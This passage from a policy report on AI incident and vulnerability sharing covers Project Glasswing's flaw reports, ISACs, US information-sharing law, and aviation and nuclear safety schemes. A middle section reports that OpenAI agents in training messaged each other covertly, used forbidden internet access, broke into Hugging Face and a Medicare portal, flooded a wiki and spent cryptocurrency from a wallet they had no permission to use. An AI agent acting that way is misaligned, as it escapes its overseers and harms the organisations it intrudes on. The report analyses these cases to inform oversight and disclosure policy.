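Both review and repair are backlogged. The outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 12% of those reported to them. To avoid the wait for review, Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at their request. Those reports may include false alarms, so the maintainers have to check them themselves.

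On 22 May, Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source projects and that maintainers had repaired 75. It gave three reasons for the low number of repairs: most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. Maintainers have since repaired many more flaws, but the number of reports has also grown, and most of the reported flaws remain open.

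According to the same update, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair. That average presumably covers only repaired flaws, since otherwise maintainers would have cleared most of the early reports within weeks.

Companies that control their own code have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Business customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In the earlier example of five AI companies with the same flaw, each could fix it within five days of a warning. Many open-source projects don't have the staff to work that quickly, so warning them earlier doesn't speed up the repair.

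Deadlines make the shortage more dangerous. Suppose a volunteer team can repair five serious flaws a month and receives 20 reports at once. If the finder is due to publish after 90 days, the team will have repaired 15 flaws by then and five will still be open. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the deadline for serious flaws to 30 days for reports made from 1 January 2027. The same team would have 15 open flaws at that deadline, although it could ask for a 14-day extension if it was making progress.

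Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends large numbers of reports. If it sent this team five a month, the team would keep up, but Anthropic would hold back the last five flaws for three months, and someone with a similar model could find them during that time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, which is a reason to prefer short deadlines even though they are hard on maintainers.

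Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. A hospital that updates its systems twice a year could still be exposed after 30 days. The numbers of flaws found and patches released therefore don't measure how many hospitals, banks or homes are safer.

### How much the model added

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained about the May figures, saying that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

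Anthropic partly addresses the complaint about secrecy by publishing a hash of the description of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one listed. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding after listing it, but not that the flaw was important. The list had 7,349 entries in early November. The Frontier Model Forum could use the same method to prove that a warning existed without revealing a jailbreak, but it has published nothing comparable.

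In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's abilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to restrict the model, because attackers need exploits, while defenders can often repair a flaw without one.

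Epoch AI found weaker evidence for an advance in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in the public register was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But the increase coincided with up to $100 million in free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

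The model may have helped defenders most by being accurate. Epoch AI thought that it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws mattered, both of which save reviewers' time. In the November totals, 94% of the findings that outside firms checked were real. This accuracy mattered because the programme's reviewers still had more than 30,000 possible flaws to check.

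### Organisations left out

Selective access gives an AI company influence over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two developers as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A small water company or a regional hospital has systems worth attacking but would not pass a test based on harm to 100 million people. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

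A repair to widely used code protects even people who never had access to the model. If the maintainers of a common encryption library fix a flaw, a regional hospital gets the fix with its next update. This doesn't help with programs that the hospital's own staff wrote or systems that they set up badly, which attackers can also exploit.

Anthropic has also widened access. From August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), users of these products receive a suggested fix or an alert but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes a programme,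 opened in October, that offers security professionals three levels of access and accepts applications from any paid plan.

These steps address much of the objection about size, but not the one about control, because Anthropic still chooses the applicants and the government can interrupt the service. On 12 June a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related public model, Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone. A security team can keep using a written warning after a dispute like this, unlike a model it can no longer access.

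### Joint efforts to handle the reports

When several companies scan the same open-source project, its maintainer may receive a report of the same flaw from each of them, sometimes with conflicting fixes. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a joint effort called Akrites to prevent this. Its founding members include AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) as well as banks and telecom companies that would suffer from an attack (Citi, JPMorganChase, Ericsson and Vodafone).

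Akrites has one response team, which handles flaws confidentially under a single procedure and returns repairs to each project on its maintainers' terms. If nobody maintains an important piece of software, the team will repair it itself. This helps with the shortage of labour, which warnings alone would not. Members must contribute engineers or money, which limits free riding, though everyone who uses the software benefits from the repairs.

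The chief executive of Endor Labs, another founding member, said at the launch that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of flaws confirmed in recent months. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in a low figure, but Anthropic's numbers aren't much better. JPMorganChase's security chief wanted Akrites to judge its success by how many users install a fix, not by how many fixes it publishes. That would measure risk better than anything Project Glasswing has reported.

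Companies have not settled on a single place to coordinate. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* notes that the security company Chainguard announced a similar coalition, Athena, less than two weeks before Akrites. Chainguard also joined Akrites.

The US government runs a third scheme, Gold Eagle, created under an executive order on AI and security. The law firm Wiley describes it in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily report software flaws they found with AI. Gold Eagle checks the submissions, removes duplicates and reports confirmed flaws to software makers through an existing government-backed platform. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly manage it.

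Gold Eagle's value will depend on what companies submit. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* noted that outsiders did not know which companies were taking part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said there was little detail about how the scheme would protect companies that volunteer information. Older industries have worked on the same problem for more than 25 years.

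### How an ISAC circulates a warning

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which their companies exchange security warnings. American financial companies set up theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged the operators of critical infrastructure to create such centres. FS-ISAC now has thousands of members in many countries.

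Suppose a bank's staff receive an email that appears to come from a supplier but carries malicious software. They send FS-ISAC the sender's address, a hash of the attached file and a short description, and they can leave out the bank's name. The centre's analysts remove other details that would identify the bank, compare the report with information from other members, governments and security firms, and send out an alert. Another bank can then add the address and the hash to its filters to block the same email.

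The sender also marks how widely the information may be shared. ISACs commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four labels that Akrites has adopted too.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

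Companies that fear embarrassment or questions from their regulator are more willing to report under these rules. AI developers could easily use the same labels, but it is harder to keep a sender anonymous among the Forum's six members than among several thousand banks.

A bank can also act on a typical alert more easily than an AI developer can act on a jailbreak. Blocking an address takes minutes and seldom harms the bank's business. Fixing a model may require further training and can make it refuse legitimate requests, so a developer has more reason to delay even after a clear warning.

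### What the 2015 Act protects

American companies that exchange such warnings rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information about attacks and weaknesses, and "defensive measures" against them. It protects companies that share these under its rules, with the government or each other, from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. Companies must first remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

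The Act also makes it safer for companies to share information with the government. Officials cannot release the information in response to a freedom-of-information request, and sharing a document does not waive a company's right to keep it confidential in court, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. Wiley's lawyers add that the Act offers some protection from regulatory enforcement. Sharing is voluntary, and the protection for exchanging a warning does not extend to the weak security that made it necessary.

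The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a funding law signed in February 2026 restored it retroactively for one year. A further stopgap extends the law until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to renew the protections until 2035.

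Members of both parties support renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants the law to also ban the government from pressuring social media companies over what users post, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The uncertainty is a rough test of how much the legal protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were new to it. Established members have working relationships and lawyers who know the rules, which a company deciding whether to join lacks. AI developers are more like the newcomers, so an unstable law may deter them more than it has deterred the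 banks.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers AI risks. Daniel believed its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. A separate bill from July 2026 follows the Act's model. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write malicious software is fairly close to an ordinary cyber threat, but a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on the Act to share a discovery that a model can guide a novice through dangerous work with a biological virus.

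### Evidence that sharing works

The government's own channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, has struggled to find contributors. The Department of Homeland Security set it up under the 2015 Act to pass indicators quickly between computers in government and industry. In 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, although many more received the data. In 2020, the department's inspector general concluded that the information was of poor quality partly because so few organisations contributed. In 2024, the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after a major federal contributor stopped sharing.

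These figures come from one government service, and companies may be more willing to contribute to an ISAC that their own industry runs. Still, they show that an exchange can have many members but depend on a few of them. The Cyber Threat Alliance tries to prevent this by requiring every member to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence. This stops companies from only reading what others share, though some may send information of little value to meet the quota.

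*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) examines a volunteer group that more than 4,000 people joined during the COVID-19 pandemic to share malicious internet addresses. Most of what the group circulated came from existing industry sources, and established detection services had already detected 58.4% of the addresses on its blocklist when they appeared there. For addresses related to COVID-19, the group's original focus, those services had already detected only 25.1%. The group's warnings were therefore much more likely to be new when they concerned its own subject, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's preference for a narrow scope.

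There is better evidence that a warning can prompt a repair. In 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, Durumeric and colleagues looked for organisations that had still not fixed it. They emailed a randomly chosen half and contacted the rest later, as they describe in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. By the time they contacted the second group, 39.5% of the first had repaired their systems, compared with 26.8% of the second. Because the groups were random, the difference is good evidence that the warning had an effect, although most of the organisations that received it early had still not made the repair.

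It is much harder to show that members of a sharing centre suffer fewer breaches. Large banks join ISACs, but they also spend more on security and attract more attacks, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would be misleading. Companies that share information may also detect more break-ins, which would make them look less secure. The main evidence for ISACs is therefore the effect of individual warnings and members' willingness to keep paying.

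### Centres for AI risks

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle, which followed about a year later, covers only part of that, collecting flaws that AI finds in software. An AI-ISAC could also warn a hospital that attackers had found a way to manipulate the model it uses to summarise patients' records.

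Existing organisations have taken on some of this work. FS-ISAC's working group on AI risk published six papers in February 2024, on subjects such as attacks on AI systems and how to assess AI vendors. The papers give bank staff general guidance rather than warnings of particular threats. In October 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme for companies to exchange anonymised accounts of incidents involving AI systems.

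A centre that serves one industry cannot, on its own, warn everyone affected by a fault in a model that many industries use. If a bank discovers that a customer can trick its AI assistant into revealing other people's account details, FS-ISAC can warn other banks to switch off the affected feature. But only the model's developer can repair the model, and hospitals that use the same model will not see an alert meant for banks. To protect them too, someone has to pass the warning to the developer and to the centres that serve other industries.

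## Who was told about the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' systems, which the company had not intended. Fairly complete dates are available for two of these break-ins, one at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and the other at a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In both cases OpenAI had to warn others about its own models, so the records show how quickly such warnings spread and who receives them.

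### Hugging Face: nine days

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of software in the research environment. They shut it down, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed testing on 7 July.

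The agents then found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company had stopped the agents and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model powered them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these on 20 July, they learned that it had already cancelled two of them because of a break-in at Hugging Face. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

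OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. But it made the connection only because Hugging Face had caught the intruders itself and could compare findings. A victim with weaker defences might not have had any findings to compare.

### Medicare: 83 days

The Medicare breach happened earlier but took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June an agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and test runs.

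On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Staff began to assess the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

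*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had made the breach public by 24 September. According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

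| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Government hears | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September (Services Australia), about 19 September (prime minister's office) |
| Rival developers hear | By 21 July, from public statements | By 24 September, from public statements |
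| Public hears | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | By 24 September |

Rivals may have heard earlier in private. The dates in their row are the latest by which they could have known.

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days before Services Australia received the email, but did not pass the news on. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Yet OpenAI (2026) had already said, in a 28 July update to its first statement on Hugging Face, that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

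OpenAI told JFrog about a software flaw within a day, probably because the software industry has an established routine for reporting flaws to the maker. OpenAI followed much the same routine for Medicare, although it was reporting that an AI agent had broken into a government system. Services Australia's staff treated the email as a report of a possible vulnerability, checked it and began repairs. That was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but it did not bring in the officials responsible for AI policy.

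The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents like this one. The second finding is more persuasive because a department reviewing its own government has some reason to blame the company.

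### The cases that came out later

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed a third incident on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

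OpenAI published a disclosure framework and its first six reports on 16 September. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model made a purchase on 26 June with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

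OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more. These figures suggest a serious effort to catch up, but they also show how little the company had known about its agents' activity in the spring, when a warning to other developers would have been most useful.

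### Whether an industry association carried a warning

There is no public evidence that the Frontier Model Forum or any other industry association warned other developers about these incidents or the signs that preceded them. The Forum's agreement would have allowed such a warning, because the Forum lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities that members may tell each other about.

Someone may have sent a warning despite the lack of evidence. The Forum's exchange is confidential, and OpenAI's staff could also have called their counterparts at Google or Anthropic.

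OpenAI is unlikely to have warned its competitors early. It acknowledges in its technical report that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI could have privately warned competitors about the Medicare breach from August, but any warning before 10 September would have reached them before the victim knew about the break-in.

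Others in the industry had to ask for information publicly. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain what had happened. *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (ITPro, 2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for the industry to study. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, so a confidential exchange among the Forum's six companies would have left out the company that was attacked. For the same reason, these requests don't show what the Forum's members knew.

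OpenAI shared most of the details publicly, first in August at Black Hat, a security conference, and later in the technical report. Any developer, including one in China, could use those details to check its own test environments for similar weaknesses. Hugging Face had also published a lesson for defenders from its own analysis of the attack. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its staff's requests for help with the analysis, so they used an openly available Chinese model on their own computers.

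In the industry's most visible collective response, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to build free defensive tools that security teams can run themselves. RTHK's *Tech giants launch AI security alliance after attack* (2026) reported that the breach had prompted the launch. Such tools could help the next victim investigate an attack, but they don't give one developer a way to learn what another has just seen its agents do.

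### What the law now requires

Several governments have decided, or are deciding, not to leave such notices to the companies.

| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | State emergency services office |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | European Commission's AI Office |
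| Australia, planned AI Standards | Bill expected in early 2027 | "Rapid", no figure yet | National government |

The New York rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

If both American rules had applied to the Medicare breach and the time for reporting had started on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, 57 days after the break-in, and California's on 27 August, 69 days after it. OpenAI sent its email after 83 days, so even the stricter rule would have shortened the delay by only 26 days. No reporting deadline can start before the company discovers the incident. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay more, and OpenAI says it has now extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning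 and evaluation traffic.

The American reports would also have gone to American officials, so Services Australia would have had to wait for someone to pass on the news. None of the four laws is designed mainly to warn a developer's competitors.

California's rule probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach injured nobody. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Because California exempts these reports from public-records requests, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one about any of its incidents.

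The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends largely on the harm done, but the Commission has stronger powers than the American states. Since August 2026 it has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…*, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Act does not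 cover the period before a model goes on sale, when most of the known incidents happened.

Australia's plan comes closest to covering what happened. The rapid review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", whether or not anyone is hurt. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that agreeing to consider mandatory reporting does not make reporting mandatory. The same day, however, Albanese announced six obligations for frontier developers, including rapid notice of significant incidents, and a regulator to enforce them. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, notes that the government has not yet set the thresholds and penalties.

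### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that badly designed reporting duties would make companies tell each other less. Suppose developer A sees its agents evade a control during a test, with no harm done, and considers telling developer B. If the law requires A to report such events, its message to B becomes dated proof of what A knew, and a regulator could use it to show that A reported late. B also has a reason not to want the message, because it would probably search its own records after reading it and have to report the same behaviour if it found it there. Lawyers at both companies might advise against the exchange.

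Criminal liability would make companies more reluctant to share warnings. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prosecutors could then use a company's candid account of a near miss to help show that the company knew its precautions were weak before a later incident caused harm.

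The Forum also warns that broad definitions in mandatory reporting rules could overwhelm officials with minor reports, and that short deadlines could produce premature and unreliable ones if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. It adds that officials who receive a report may not be able to act on it. The Medicare case supports this, since even a prompt email would have gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

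Those who disagree point to what happened without an effective duty. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, concluded from the Hugging Face intrusion that voluntary initiatives cannot replace government oversight. MeriTalk reported that a coalition wrote to the US administration on 30 July, asking it to examine whether existing reporting mechanisms were adequate. The Medicare dates, which came out later, strengthened their case. OpenAI waited at least 29 days and showed no sign of fearing a regulator's deadline. It published its disclosure framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki incident.

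Kwon's testimony also weakens the Forum's point about deadlines. OpenAI delayed to establish the facts, which is the reason the Forum gives, and then decided the delay was a mistake. A law can address both concerns by requiring a short first notice within days and a fuller analysis later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is some evidence against the fear that requiring companies to report would make them share less, though neither could easily have said otherwise to a parliament angry about a hacked health portal. They may also prefer a rule that binds their competitors too, because voluntary disclosure makes only the more open companies look bad.

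Nobody has measured whether reporting duties reduce sharing between AI developers. California's rule had been in force for more than four months when the Forum wrote in May that shared information had led to concrete improvements, so the rule evidently did not stop the sharing. But the rule is limited mainly to deaths and catastrophes, so it would hardly affect messages about jailbreaks. A broader duty, like Australia's, would be a better test if the Forum published how many warnings its members sent before and after it took effect.

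Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring a company to report a break-in whether or not it had told anyone else, while ensuring that sending or receiving a warning would neither start a deadline nor count as evidence of a late report. The Australian review favours a similar combination, in which legal requirements for prompt information support close cooperation with developers, and it recommends exchanging staff with AI companies. Near misses are harder to handle. The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May had harmed nobody, but they were the most useful thing another developer could have learned about before July. A reporting duty broad enough to cover them would also cover much harmless behaviour, while a voluntary scheme would have left the decision whether to share them with staff who did not yet see why they mattered.

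## What aviation and nuclear power achieved by sharing safety information

Airlines and nuclear power companies have exchanged reports of near misses for decades, and AI companies point to both industries as models, as the Frontier Model Forum did in its May 2026 brief. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), cites an aviation scheme run by NASA as its example.

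*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Both industries did become much safer, but regulation and technology were changing at the same time and may explain some of the improvement. A voluntary programme in the chemical industry achieved little in its first years.

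### How pilots report their own mistakes

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the system as one example of incident reporting outside AI.

Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes one such report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (August 2026). A controller told Accascina to remain clear of a busy area of airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. Accascina understood "you are cleared" and flew through a corner of the area. No accident followed, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision elsewhere.

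Accascina was willing to report the mistake because NASA cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA also protects the pilot's identity, and the FAA grants limited immunity to pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation. Individual reports stay confidential, but NASA publishes the lessons for all pilots in an open database and a bulletin called CALLBACK.

Airlines run similar programmes for their own employees. According to an FAA paper published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, these programmes have improved training, flight procedures and maintenance procedures.

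The FAA is still adding legal protection for volunteered safety information. On 28 October 2026 it finalised an order that generally exempts information given voluntarily to several joint government-industry groups from freedom-of-information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The FAA had argued that participants might otherwise withhold sensitive information. The exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish data that does not identify anyone.

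### From terrain warnings to safer routes

One of those groups, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), turns safety information into agreed measures. It began work in 1997, according to NASA, one of its members. A 2008 overview by CAST also lists airline associations, pilots' unions and the rival manufacturers Airbus and Boeing as members.

CAST's work on controlled flight into terrain shows how it uses data to fix safety problems. In these accidents, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually because they have lost track of their position or height. *Safer Skies*, an article from the American pilots' union ALPA, describes how CAST set up joint teams from government, airlines and unions to deal with this and other hazards. Analysis teams studied how the accidents happened, and implementation teams planned the remedies.

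The most important remedy was a device that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the ground and warns the crew to climb. In 2000 the FAA required airlines to install these devices by 2005, so a fix that people often credit to voluntary cooperation was also a legal requirement.

In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which combines FAA records with flight data and crew reports from airlines. MITRE, the non-profit that also runs an exchange for AI incidents, holds the airlines' data and removes details that would identify them. By April 2019, participants included 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2019).

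*Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* describes how an airline can compare its own terrain warnings with the other airlines' combined record. Suppose ten airlines each receive two warnings a month on the approach to the same airport. Each might blame its own crews, but 20 warnings a month in one place suggest that the route passes too close to a ridge. The FAA can then move the route, and the airlines can see within months whether the warnings stop. According to NBAA, many operators have too little data to discover such risks alone.

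Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counted 19 safety measures that came from the pooled data. CAST checks whether its measures work and changes those that don't.

### What the 83% figure measures

Between 1998 and 2008, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83%, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. CAST's original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% by 2007. The two measures can give different results because an accident rate counts every fatal accident equally, while fatality risk is usually calculated by weighting each accident by the share of people on board who died, then dividing by the number of flights.

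Fatality risk is closer than the accident rate to what passengers care about, but it can improve because crashes become easier to survive as well as because fewer occur. Suppose an industry has two fatal accidents in one period. One kills everyone on board and the other kills 10%, for a total of 1.1 full planeloads. In a later period with the same number of flights, two fatal accidents each kill 10%, for a total of 0.2. The accident rate has not changed, but fatality risk has fallen by 82%.

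Fatal crashes are also so rare that the choice of years can change the result. The comparison ends in a favorable year, 2008, which CAST's successful award nomination described as the safest in the history of commercial aviation. The following February, a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people.

The FAA credits the improvement to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, because every American airline was under the same rules and no group of airlines went without CAST's work. ASIAS can explain very little of the decline, since it started only in the second-to-last year of the period. Confidential reporting to NASA had been running for more than two decades by 1998, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden improvement after that.

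The types of accident that nearly disappeared are better evidence for CAST. The FAA says the combined efforts virtually eliminated several traditional causes of accidents, including flight into terrain, wind shear and failure to complete checklists. CAST had worked on flight into terrain, so we would expect those accidents to decline if its measures helped, though compulsory warning devices must deserve much of the credit.

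CAST then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators later counted more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters had passed close to each other near the airport. The helicopter route had stayed the same despite these warning signs in the data.

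### How nuclear companies came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same valve failure and the same mistake had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The operators there corrected the mistake in time, but nobody clearly warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

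President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the commission's recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO circulates lessons from events at one plant to the others, as an industry-run warning service might do for AI, but it also inspects its members.

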